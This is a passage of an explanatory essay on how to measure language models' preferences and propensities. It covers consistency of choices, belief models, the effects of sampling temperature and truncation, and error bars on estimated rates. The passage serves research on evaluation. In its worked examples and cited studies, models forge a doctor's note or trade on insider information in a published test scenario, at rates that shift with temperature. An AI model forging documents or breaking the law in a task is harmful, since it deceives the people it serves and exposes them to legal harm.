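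One test is to offer a model an outcome it has said it prefers and see whether it works harder. This requires tasks where effort makes a difference. The post *do llms have desires* reports that telling models to give their absolute best effort did not improve their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, so the experimenters switched to tasks such as persuasive essays, grant abstracts and translations, where the instruction did help. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences to get better work out of them and found no reliable effect. A person who strongly wanted something would usually make some effort to get it, so this counts against reading the fitted utilities as desires, though it does not show that the choices are noise.

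The setting matters too. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without any such task. The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another varied much more. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and the amount of money a model treated as equivalent to a human life could nearly double. They did not try to determine whether the preferences shifted or the models were guessing what users wanted in each setting. Either way, a 70-to-30 split on the councillor's question when it is asked on its own may not hold when the model is drafting the council's newsletter.

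Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, directly tested the assumption of a single order. They asked seven open models to choose between jokes, between people to sacrifice in a car accident, between cities by population and between isotopes by half-life. Suppose each option has one value and all options are equally noisy. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

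Breaking the rule doesn't necessarily count against Mazeika and colleagues' version of Thurstone's model, which gives each outcome its own amount of noise and so can break the rule without any mixture of orders. If a model's view of the marsh fluctuates a lot while its views of the library and the car park hardly change, the library could beat the car park almost every time, while the marsh, with a higher average value than either, beats the car park only 69 per cent of the time. But independent bell-curve noise cannot produce a true cycle, because the option with the higher average always wins more than half of the choices. Chawla and colleagues did find cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

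A mixture of firm orders can easily produce cycles. Suppose a model ranks marsh over library over car park in a third of conversations, library over car park over marsh in another third, and car park over marsh over library in the rest. Then the marsh beats the library, the library beats the car park, and the car park beats the marsh, each two times in three. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of this kind, with some random choices added, and these usually predicted held-back pairs at least as well as a single order. The gains were largest for the accident dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of orders needed varied widely between models. On the accident dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five.

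The orders in a mixture need not represent different characters, though. DeepSeek-R1 14B also needed about three orders to account for its answers about city populations. Denver came 41st out of 50 in the most heavily weighted order and third in the two others. Population is a matter of fact, so this looks like confusion about Denver rather than a disagreement over values. Chawla and colleagues also say that they cannot separate a mixture from noise that affects several options at once, and that nobody has independently confirmed the orders they inferred.

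### One belief behind sixteen answers

A choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. A model that firmly puts wildlife first might still split 70 to 30 if it doubted that the restoration would work. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities along with its decision, then infer the preferences that best explain the decisions. The method is useful only if models have something like stable beliefs.

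Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether they do. The experiment covered three domains:

- In medicine, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In the party game Werewolf, in which one player secretly works against the others, it read a transcript and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf.
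- In social science, it read about two versions of a survey experiment and judged which would produce the higher average result.

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each domain and asked for 16 outputs on each case, all at a temperature of 1. Three were judgements of probability, one given as a number and two on a five-step scale. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to test the patient. Twelve of these came with instructions about when to say yes, in three forms that should lead to the same decision. For example, a model might be told that it should act if the probability was above 20 per cent, that it would win four points if right and lose one if wrong, or that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm.

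They then assumed that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 outputs for a case. The chance of a "yes" to decision $j$ had to rise with $z$:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1 - P(\text{yes}_j)} = a_j + b_j \log \frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad b_j > 0$$

Here $a_j$ sets how readily the model says yes to that decision, and $b_j$ sets how sharply the answer depends on the belief. To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from some of the outputs on new cases and used it to predict the others. They scored the predictions by concordance, roughly the share of pairs of cases the predictions ordered correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weaker ones, whose answers also depended more on which of the equivalent instructions they got. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one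 did not detectably improve the predictions.

For capable models, 16 answers to differently worded questions behave like noisy readings of one underlying state. For the best models, just asking for a probability achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the other answers.

Smolin and Wilder also asked whether the belief belonged to the model or to a particular run. They had a model reason about a case several times without giving a number, then sampled several answers continuing from each passage of reasoning. If the weights fixed the belief, answers on a case would vary by about the same amount whether or not they shared a passage. In the two models they tested, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, about half of the variation lay between passages. Answers from the same passage also usually predicted each other better than answers from different passages did, though the latter still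 had some predictive value. Two runs with the same weights and transcript could therefore differ on whether the player was probably the werewolf.

All of this concerns beliefs, so it bears on values only by analogy. If a model's support for wildlife worked like its suspicion of a Werewolf player, a single number, varying somewhat from run to run, would predict its answers about marshes, bypasses and pesticides. But there are reasons to expect values to fit this pattern less closely. Decision theory specifies how someone with a 30 per cent belief should act at each threshold, but no comparable theory specifies how much someone who values marshes should give up to protect one. Training also pushes models towards true answers about kidney disease, but there may be no agreed answer about the marsh to push them towards.

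### Stance and decisiveness

To separate the strength of a preference from noise, one needs a second measurement of the preference, on its own scale. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, has one. The study used 20 moral dilemmas and ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, 1.35 million trials in all. Huang first had each model rate how acceptable the two possible courses of action were, on scales such as 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with various wordings. The average rating of one course minus that of the other, rescaled to run from −1 to +1, gives the model's stance, $\theta$. Separately, Huang made the models choose, and fitted

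$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of choosing the first course, and $m$ is the bias toward either course that comes from the form of the question. The number $s$ measures decisiveness. As its stance crosses zero, the model switches from one course to the other abruptly when $s$ is small and gradually when $s$ is large.

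When $m$ is zero, a model chooses the first course 70 per cent of the time if $\theta/s$ is 0.85. This is Luce's ratio again, with the numerator now taken from the ratings. Every trial ran at a temperature of 1, yet $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, so Huang treats $s$ as separate from temperature. At the lowest $s$, where the model's choices are sharpest, a 70-to-30 split implies a stance of about 0.025, which is nearly neutral. At the highest $s$, where they are most gradual, it implies a stance of about 0.8, close to the strongest possible. Two models could therefore give the councillor identical percentages when one is nearly neutral and the other has a strong preference. If a new argument moved each model's stance by 0.1 towards the marsh, the sharp model would go from 70 to about 98 per cent and the gradual one only to about 72.

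The method assumes that ratings and choices express the same stance. Huang found that ratings from equivalent versions typically differed by about 0.14. This is small on a scale from −1 to +1, but it makes a stance of 0.025 hard to tell from zero. Ratings also aren't comparable across models, so a stance of 0.8 in one may not be as strong as 0.8 in another. Within one model, though, Huang's approach can distinguish a near tie from a strong preference that shows only weakly in the model's choices.

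### Samples that would separate the readings

The councillor's 1,000 conversations contain one choice each, so they cannot show whether repeated choices from the same conversation would agree. A researcher could adapt Smolin and Wilder's branching test by having the model discuss the town's needs without choosing a project, copying the transcript, and asking the model for a decision in each copy. Asking twice in one conversation would be less informative, because the model can see its first answer and may repeat it to be consistent.

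If the split comes from slips or near ties that occur independently in each answer, two copies of the same transcript will agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), as often as two unrelated conversations. If the conversation has already settled whether the model acts as a nature lover or a bookworm, the copies will always agree. If values behave like the beliefs in Smolin and Wilder's test, where half the variation was between passages, the copies will agree about 79 per cent of the time.

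Agreement among the copies doesn't prove that there is a character. The discussion may have mentioned flooding, which is a reason to protect the marsh whoever is speaking. The researcher should also ask the copies about other things, such as whether to route a bypass through a wood. A nature lover would protect both the marsh and the wood, while a remark about flooding should have little effect on the answer about the wood.

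Money can separate a weak preference from a strong but noisy one, in much the same way as Huang's ratings. Economists use price lists, in which each row offers a slightly different deal, and *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) includes them among ten types of choice test for language models. Suppose the library comes with an extra grant, and the model values each pound of it equally. For a weak preference, let the marsh's lead be worth £8,500 and the noise scale be £10,000. For a strong one, let both be ten times larger. Luce's rule then gives these invented results:

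| Extra grant for the library | Weak preference, little noise | Strong preference, much noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% choose the marsh | 70% choose the marsh |
| £20,000 | 24% | 66% |
| £85,000 | under 1% | 50% |

If the characters had firm views, the marsh's share would instead stay near 70 per cent as the grant grew, then fall suddenly once the grant was large enough to win over the nature lovers.

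To test whether the model is predicting people's answers, the researcher could give it questions from public opinion polls. A single match would mean little, but if the model's splits match the public's across dozens of questions, 55 to 45 on some and 90 to 10 on others, prediction becomes a good explanation. The researcher could also ask the model what share of people would choose the marsh. If it estimates about 40 per cent but picks the marsh 70 per cent of the time, it is probably not copying its own estimate of public opinion.

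The results could also support both readings at once. A model might imitate the public by playing one person in each conversation, a nature lover 70 per cent of the time and a bookworm the rest. Its answers would then be consistent within a conversation, vary between conversations and match the polls overall.

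## Does temperature change a model's values or only how they show?

The model that advised the town on its inheritance chose the marsh 700 times in 1,000 at a temperature of 1. If each answer came down to one draw between the tokens "marsh" and "library", the same model, given the same question, would choose the marsh about 845 times at a temperature of 0.5 and about 604 times at 2. In a single draw between two tokens, temperature changes how often the model chooses the marsh, but the marsh stays ahead at every temperature. But refusing, lying and breaking the law are not single tokens, and a change of temperature can reverse whether a model usually does them.

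### One way to refuse and two ways to comply

Write $p_i$ for the probability of token $i$ at a temperature of 1. Dividing the scores by $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling, so the odds between two tokens are

$$\frac{p_i(T)}{p_j(T)} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/T}$$

The ranking of the tokens therefore stays the same, as noted earlier.

Several tokens usually lead to the same behaviour, so the most likely token may not lead to the most likely behaviour. Suppose a model's first token settles whether it will forge a doctor's note. At a temperature of 1, it opens with "I" with probability 0.40 and then always refuses. It opens with "Sure" or "Here" with probability 0.30 each and then always writes the note, so it writes the note with probability 0.60.

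| Temperature | "I" (refuses) | "Sure" (complies) | "Here" (complies) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.317 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 0.612 | 0.194 | 0.194 | 39% |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The odds of compliance are $2 \times (0.30/0.40)^{1/T}$. The 2 is the number of openings that lead to a forged note and does not depend on temperature, while the other factor shrinks as $T$ falls. Forging and refusing are equally likely at a temperature of about 0.415. The model mostly forges above that temperature and mostly refuses below it, although "I" is the most probable token in every row.

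A high temperature favours behaviour with many possible openings, and a low one favours whichever behaviour has the single most probable opening. The effect of temperature can therefore depend on incidental wording. If a model always opened with "Sure" when it complied (probability 0.60) and split its refusals between two openings (0.20 each), it would comply 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 82 per cent at 0.5, and always under greedy decoding.

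As temperature rises, the rate of a behaviour can increase and then decrease. Suppose that at temperature 1 the opening "I" has a probability of 0.45 and leads to a refusal, "Sure" has a probability of 0.40 and leads to a forged note, and fifteen rarer openings, at 0.01 each, all lead to refusals. Under greedy decoding the model never forges the note. The forgery rate rises to 44 per cent at a temperature of about 0.6, then falls to 40 per cent at 1 and 23 per cent at 2, because the rare openings together become more probable.

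### What happens over a long reply

Real replies involve hundreds of draws, and temperature affects each one. Suppose a model drafts a reply in 50 steps, and at a temperature of 1 each step has a 1 per cent chance of irreversibly turning the text towards forging the note. The chance of a forged note is then $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39 per cent. At a temperature of 0.7, the chance at each step falls to about 0.14 per cent and the total to 7 per cent. At 0.5, the total is about 0.5 per cent, nearly eighty times lower than at a temperature of 1. A model that reasons at length before it acts has many such steps, so we should expect temperature to affect its conduct more than it affects a one-word answer.

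Greedy decoding also need not find the most probable reply, because it picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose the model that opens with "I" 40 per cent of the time can then continue its refusal in ten roughly equally likely ways, while "Sure" always continues in the same way. Greedy decoding produces one of the refusals, which has a probability of about 0.04 at a temperature of 1, although the reply that begins with "Sure" has a probability of 0.30.

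### Replies that truncation removes

Truncation, unlike a low temperature, sets some probabilities to exactly zero. With a top-p of 0.5, the software keeps "I" and one of the two compliant openings, and compliance drops from 60 to 43 per cent. With a top-p of 0.4, it keeps only "I", and the model never complies.

How much of a behaviour remains under top-k sampling depends on how its probability is spread over tokens. Suppose two models each comply with a forgery request 10 per cent of the time and otherwise refuse, always with the same first token. The first model always starts its compliant replies with one token, which has a probability of 0.10, while the second uses any of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.002 each. A top-k of 5, which keeps only the five most likely tokens, leaves the first model's compliance at 10 per cent but cuts the second's to 0.9 per cent, although the two models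 do not seem to differ in how much they object to forgery.

A model whose forged notes are all cut off by top-p sampling resembles the earlier model with a filter that deletes forged notes from its drafts. The tendency to forge notes remains in the weights, and the forged notes will return if an operator raises top-p. But here there are no drafts to read, so the only evidence of the tendency is in the token probabilities before the cut, which users of a hosted model may not be able to see.

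Truncation also removes tokens that would have improved the reply. A model that has started to write a forged note might have a 3 per cent chance of continuing with "Wait" and then abandoning the forgery. A top-p of 0.95 can exclude that token, so an operator who narrows the sampling to make a model safer may make it less likely to correct itself.

### A sweep through eleven temperatures

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, measured how much temperature matters in practice. They used a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had already published, in which a model trades shares for a firm and has the chance to act on inside information. They ran seven models at every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, 300 times at each, with a top-p of 1.0 so that truncation played no part. The patterns they describe cover six of the models:

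| Model | Runs in which it broke the rules |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at temperature 0, rising to 53.3% at 0.6, then falling |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at temperature 0, about 30% from 0.7 upwards |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59% to 76% throughout, drifting down slightly as temperature rises |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | Close to 0% throughout |

DeepSeek's rate rose from 16 runs in 300 at temperature zero to 160 in 300 at 0.6. Chance cannot account for a gap that large, since repeated batches of 300 runs at one temperature differed by only 3 to 10 percentage points. Batches differed as much at temperature zero as at other temperatures, which fits the earlier finding that greedy decoding on a busy server is not exactly repeatable. More than half of Qwen's increase had occurred by temperature 0.3, so a setting many programmers would consider cautious already gave results far from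 those at zero.

The comparison to a volume control fits Mistral fairly well, since it mostly trades on the tip and does so slightly more often at a lower temperature. It does not fit DeepSeek, which rarely trades on the tip at temperature zero but does so about half the time at 0.6. In their main study, Libert and colleagues also score models on how far a rate $p$ lies from an even split, using $1 - 4p(1-p)$, and they treat a score near zero as a sign that randomness is driving the choice. By this formula DeepSeek would score 0.80 at temperature zero and less than 0.01 at 0.6, so whether it has a settled policy on insider trading depends on the temperature.

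In a single draw between two tokens, the less probable one becomes steadily more likely as the temperature rises. So if the decline in DeepSeek's curve after 0.6 is more than noise, the verdict must depend on several openings, several draws or both, as in the invented examples above. Libert and colleagues did not test which of these is the case.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found an even more complete change at a temperature of 2. In choices about which patient should receive a kidney, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o almost always expressed indecision, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B showed no significant change. Temperature doesn't change which token is most likely, so a single draw cannot turn a rare answer into the usual one. The indecision must have come from many individually rare openings that together became common, or have built up over a series of tokens. At a temperature of 2, a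 token that would be a 99-to-1 favourite at a temperature of 1 is only about a 10-to-1 favourite, and this happens at every step. Some of the indecision may have come from the text becoming incoherent, which would make it weak evidence of how the models weigh one patient against another.

### Why a ranking can hold while a rate swings

Trhlik and colleagues found almost no effect of temperature. They asked models to compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes", a more interesting culture or a higher life expectancy, and repeated the test on Llama 3.3 70B at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Of 150 comparisons, 8 differed significantly between temperatures, about as many as the 7 or 8 we would expect by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Changing the task, for example from a news article to a Reddit post, made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons on the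 same model.

The two results are compatible. A ranking depends mainly on which country wins each pairing, and in a simple draw temperature changes the margin but not the winner. Each country is also compared with 14 others, so a shift in one pairing has little effect on its place in the list.

Many of Llama's preferences were also lopsided, with one country winning every consistent decision in a pairing. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 moves a 99 to 1 split by less than a percentage point, but it turns a 60 to 40 split into 88 to 12. Rates change most when a model is close to a tipping point, and DeepSeek was evidently close to one about insider trading.

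The method of analysis also made an effect of temperature harder to detect. Trhlik and colleagues left out the trials in which a model changed its answer when they swapped the order of the options, about a fifth of the total. The model was least sure in those trials, so temperature would affect them most. The statistical test then pools the differences over all 105 pairs of countries. A lower temperature makes the stronger country in each pair win more often and the weaker one less often, and these changes tend to cancel out in a pooled total. The test is good at detecting a shift towards particular countries, but it could miss a general sharpening. Trhlik and colleagues therefore show that one model's order of preference held steady, but not that the rates at which it chose each country did.

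### Calculating the curve without sampling

When a model's answer is a single token, a researcher with access to the token probabilities can calculate the effect of temperature instead of running the model at every setting. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had models play 100 characters and answer a 30-question moral questionnaire, starting each reply with a whole number from 0 to 5. For five OpenAI models, they took the probabilities of the six digits and calculated how each temperature would change them. As a check, they drew 50 samples per question from the smallest models at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and these agreed well with the calculated curves.

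Robustness is one divided by the average standard deviation of a character's ratings, so it is high when a character keeps giving the same rating. Susceptibility is how much the average ratings differ between characters. As the temperature rose, robustness fell quickly and susceptibility changed more moderately.

An invented question shows why. At a temperature of 1, a character rates it 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, giving a mean of 3.10 and a standard deviation of 0.70. At a temperature of 0.1, the mean is 3.01 and the standard deviation is 0.08. The mean barely changes, but if every question were like this one, robustness would rise ninefold.

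The models' robustness curves did not cross in the temperature range that Costa and colleagues studied, so the same model was steadier throughout. In principle, the order can change with temperature. For example, one model might answer 3 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4, while another answers 4 with probability 0.95 and 0 with probability 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the first model is steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.49 against 0.87. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 reverses the order, with standard deviations of 0.37 for the first model and 0.01 for the second.

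Costa and colleagues ran their main comparison of 15 models at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60-to-40 split between two ratings into 98 to 2. A model whose ratings still vary at that temperature must often give two ratings nearly equal probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a robustness of about 108, while DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models had about 3.3. The gap is real, but it mostly measures how often each model is nearly undecided. A comparison at a temperature of 1 would also have measured how widely each model's answers spread.

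### Temperature and decisiveness

A low temperature makes a model look more certain, so it is natural to ask whether a decisive model is just a cold one. In Huang's model of moral judgements, the chance of choosing one course depends on the stance $\theta$ divided by the decisiveness parameter $s$, where a small $s$ means abrupt switches. If the answer is a single token, a temperature other than 1 adds another divisor. Leaving out the bias from the form of the question,

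$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta}{s\,T}\right)$$

We can therefore work out only the product of $s$ and $T$ from the percentages. Separating them requires the token scores, and Huang did this with two open-weight models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Qwen3.6 35B, sampled at a temperature of 1.

Huang first compared how often each answer came up with the probability implied by the token scores. If the sampler follows only its setting, the effective temperature should be 1, and it was 1.00 for Nemotron and 0.90 for Qwen. Huang then fitted the link between stance and choice and found $s$ between 0.27 and 0.30 for both models. When Huang switched on the models' reasoning, $s$ fell to 0.129 in Nemotron and 0.145 in Qwen. So decisiveness roughly doubled while the temperature stayed at about 1.

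Lowering the temperature and letting a model reason can have similar effects on how often it chooses the favoured course. With a stance of 0.2 and an $s$ of 0.27, the chance of choosing it is 68 per cent. Halving the temperature raises this to 81 per cent, and letting Qwen reason raises it to 80. But reasoning changes the scores themselves, whereas temperature only rescales scores the model has already calculated. Turning the temperature down therefore makes the model look more convinced without any further reasoning. Two models are a small sample, and the formula applies to one-token answers, not to long replies like those in the insider-trading scenario.

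### Which setting shows the values?

If DeepSeek V3.1 trades on inside information in 5 per cent of runs at one temperature and 53 per cent at another, anyone who wants to state its values as a single figure has to pick a temperature.

A temperature of 1 is arguably the least arbitrary setting. When developers train a model to predict text, they score its probabilities without rescaling them, which is equivalent to using a temperature of 1. The usual formula for reward training adjusts the same probabilities. At any other temperature, users see outputs from a distribution that training shaped only indirectly.

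Editing a model's weights can have the same effect as changing its temperature. In the last step of its calculation, a language model multiplies its internal activity by a table of weights to get the token scores. If a developer doubled every entry in that table, every score would double, and the model would behave at a temperature of 1 exactly as it used to at 0.5. The weights would be different, although the model had received no further training. People who hold that lowering the temperature changes only how values show would have to say the same about this edit, so they cannot defend their view on the grounds that temperature is a setting rather than a weight.

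In reward training, the penalty $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model acts much like temperature. In the earlier example of a model that began evenly split, halving $\beta$ raised the probability of recommending the marsh from 70 to 84 per cent, just as halving the temperature does in a single draw. Sampling at a temperature of 1 therefore shows what training produced, including the effect of whatever $\beta$ the developers happened to choose. It also shows what training failed to remove, such as the leftover 30 per cent in a model that ought to recommend the marsh every time.

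People responsible for a system tend to prefer testing it at the settings it runs at in deployment. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) takes the perspective of banking and insurance. Its method fixes the prompt and decoding settings before counting responses, and treats the results as valid only for that configuration. It also assigns costs to bad outcomes. If each illegal trade cost a bank £1,000, DeepSeek V3.1 would have an expected loss of £53 per run at temperature zero and £533 at 0.6, so the weights alone would not determine an expected loss. Libert and colleagues similarly say that the same weights can produce agents of differing moral competence, and they ran their main study at 0.7 to mimic deployment.

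The deployed temperature is the right choice for predicting how a model will behave for customers. Using it to define the model's values has an awkward result, because two companies can host the same open-weight model at different temperatures. DeepSeek V3.1 would then count as law-abiding on one website but not on the other, and an engineer could change its values by editing a configuration file. The choice between the deployed temperature and a temperature of 1 matters less than it used to, because Anthropic now fixes the temperature at 1 and Google recommends it.

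Greedy decoding can misrepresent a model's values because it picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the most probable answer. In the forgery example, it yields a refusal from a model that complies 60 per cent of the time. It also hides the difference between a 51-to-49 preference and a 99-to-1 preference. DeepSeek V3.1 would appear nearly law-abiding under greedy decoding, a setting that few of its users may choose. Greedy decoding still appeals to people who think chance has no place in a value, because it seems to produce the model's one best answer. Wagner and Abend's argument about instruction training gives this view some support, since a model trained to give the best answer ought ideally to give it every time.

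Greedy decoding also doesn't remove most of the inconsistency that people attribute to chance. In a typical configuration of Huang's main panel, which ran at a temperature of 1, about 90 per cent of the variation in a model's stance ratings came from differences between equivalent wordings, and only about 10 per cent from repeats of the same wording. Qwen3.6 usually gave the same rating when Huang repeated a question, but gave noticeably different ratings when the wording changed.

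The strictest option counts a propensity as a value only if it holds at every temperature. Three models in the insider-trading sweep meet this standard. They refused at every temperature, and also in all 27,000 further runs with changed names, tools and wording. An operator could deploy any of them in that scenario without worrying about the temperature. People expect this kind of stability from someone with principles, but it doesn't show why the models refused. Libert and colleagues point out that the models may have learned to recognise a well-known published scenario, and that their data cannot rule this out.

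The strict option fails as a definition for a different reason. Any model produces gibberish at a high enough temperature, so no preference survives at every setting. Somebody has to choose a range, which raises the original problem again. Within a sensible range, mostly rankings survive, such as which of two tokens or two countries is ahead. By this definition, DeepSeek would have no value concerning insider trading, which seems wrong for a model whose conduct changes with temperature in such a regular way.

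The same idea works better if we treat the whole curve, meaning the probability of a behaviour at each temperature, as what stays fixed. This applies the earlier argument about the weights to one behaviour and one setting. On this view, lowering the temperature changes only how the model's tendencies show, even when it reverses what the model usually does.

The curve is also more informative than any single figure. Mistral's line is nearly flat near 70 per cent, while DeepSeek's climbs steeply to 53. These are two different relations to the law, but the models would have looked fairly similar if tested only at temperature 0.6. Drawing the curve requires varying the temperature. Outside researchers could do that for all seven models in the sweep, but they can observe only one point for Claude Fable 5.2.

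## How can a model's propensities be measured?

A model's refusal rate, such as 97 in 100, is an estimate, and so is each point on a temperature curve. Researchers can make these estimates in three ways. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, run the model many times and count the results, or ask the model to state its own probabilities.

### Reading, counting and asking

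Reading token probabilities is the most exact method. If the model that advised the town had to answer with the single token "marsh" or "library", one run would give its probability of choosing the marsh, with no sampling error. Most behaviour takes more than one token, though. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, estimated that working out a model's probabilities for 300 American airports from token probabilities would take 300 to 900 passes through the model, because an airport code can span several tokens. Many providers also disclose the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens.

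Counting works for any behaviour that someone can recognise in a transcript, even in hosted models whose token scores outsiders cannot see. But it takes many runs, and the result always has some error. Asking the model for its own estimates needs the fewest runs, because one reply can contain a figure for every option.

In a pilot study of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, Huang and colleagues compared counting the model's choices with asking it for probabilities. They described a traveller leaving from Indianapolis and listed the 300 airports. In one version, the model named a single destination, and they repeated this 300 times at each temperature. In the other, it stated a probability for each destination, and they repeated this about 20 times.

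| | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations the model named | Chicago O'Hare every time | O'Hare 97%, Chicago Midway 3% |
| Probabilities the model stated | 35 destinations, with 58% on the top five | 34 destinations, with 46% on the top five |
| Divergence between the two | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The last row gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

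$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The model named O'Hare in all 300 calls at a temperature of 0.2, so a divergence of 0.64 implies that it stated a probability of only about 18 per cent for O'Hare.

Huang and colleagues preferred the stated probabilities for their purposes, because the named destinations show only the model's top pick. But the named destinations are better evidence of a propensity. Someone who used this model to book 300 separate trips from Indianapolis would be sent to Chicago almost every time. The two results are compatible, because real travellers from Indianapolis go to many places, and a model can give those places accurate probabilities and still always name the likeliest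 one. Similarly, a well-trained model should always guess heads if a coin favours heads. The stated probabilities therefore probably describe travellers rather than the model's own behaviour. This was a pilot with one model and one departure airport, so the gap may be smaller for other models or airports.

The stated probabilities were also fairly repeatable, with the same few airports near the top each time. This doesn't show that they are accurate, because a model can repeat an inaccurate description of its own behaviour as easily as an accurate one.

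### Twenty runs or three hundred

Suppose a bank puts a model through the insider-trading scenario 20 times, and the model trades on the tip in 6 runs. The observed rate is 30 per cent. If the runs are independent and the true probability is $p$, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one is the standard error,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting this figure beside every test score. An approximate 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate.

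| Runs | Runs with illegal trades | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 10.2 points | 10% to 50% |
| 300 | 90 | 2.6 points | 25% to 35% |

After 20 runs, the bank cannot tell whether the model trades illegally in a tenth of cases or in half. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, so estimating the rate to within one percentage point would take about 8,000. Comparing two models is harder because both estimated rates have errors. If one model trades illegally in 30 per cent of 300 runs and another in 36 per cent, the gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and chance could easily have produced it.

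The interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation understates the uncertainty in small tests. For 6 trades in 20 runs, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a wider interval of 12 to 54 per cent. If the model never trades in 20 runs, the approximation fails because it gives an error of zero. A model that trades illegally 14 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of making no illegal trades in 20 runs, and measuring much rarer behaviour requires other methods.

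### Why one greedy answer is a poor estimate

Researchers often save money by running each prompt once at temperature zero. Miller advises against this unless temperature zero is the setting under study. Miller's argument uses a true/false test with single-token answers, where the model's probability of answering correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. The same reasoning applies when measuring the probability that a model refuses or lies.

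The variance of these probabilities is 1/12. Greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into 1 and every probability below it into 0. Half the results are then ones and half are zeros, so their variance is 1/4, three times as large.

One random answer per question at a temperature of 1 does no better at first. Its variance is also 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from real differences between questions and 1/6 from the luck of the draw. The difference is that a researcher can reduce the luck. With $K$ answers to each question, the total is

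$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{6K}$$

which is 1/8 for four answers, half the original variance. Reading the token probabilities removes the second term altogether. Repeating a greedy run mostly produces the same ones and zeros, so its variance stays at 1/4.

Greedy answers can also give the wrong average probability across questions. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, their average is 2/3. But three-quarters of them are above one half, so greedy decoding gives 3/4. Adding more questions would make the researcher more confident in the wrong figure.

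A greedy answer gives some information about a model's propensity on a single prompt. If all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand, one greedy answer has a mean squared error of 1/12 as an estimate of the true probability, compared with 1/6 for one random answer. Averaging two random answers gives the same error as the greedy answer, and averaging three gives a lower one.

*Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) compares sampling many answers per prompt with taking one answer at temperature zero. Wu and Xiao showed models pairs of simulated patients and measured how much the choice of whom to treat first depended on details that tracked membership of a hidden group. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 20 answers per prompt at a temperature of 1 gave effects about six points smaller than one answer at temperature zero. That difference is substantial,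 since effects for an earlier DeepSeek release were above 20 points, but the main conclusions held either way. Results from single runs of GPT-5.6 Terra at its default settings varied so widely that Wu and Xiao had to repeat the measurements.

### The same question in other words

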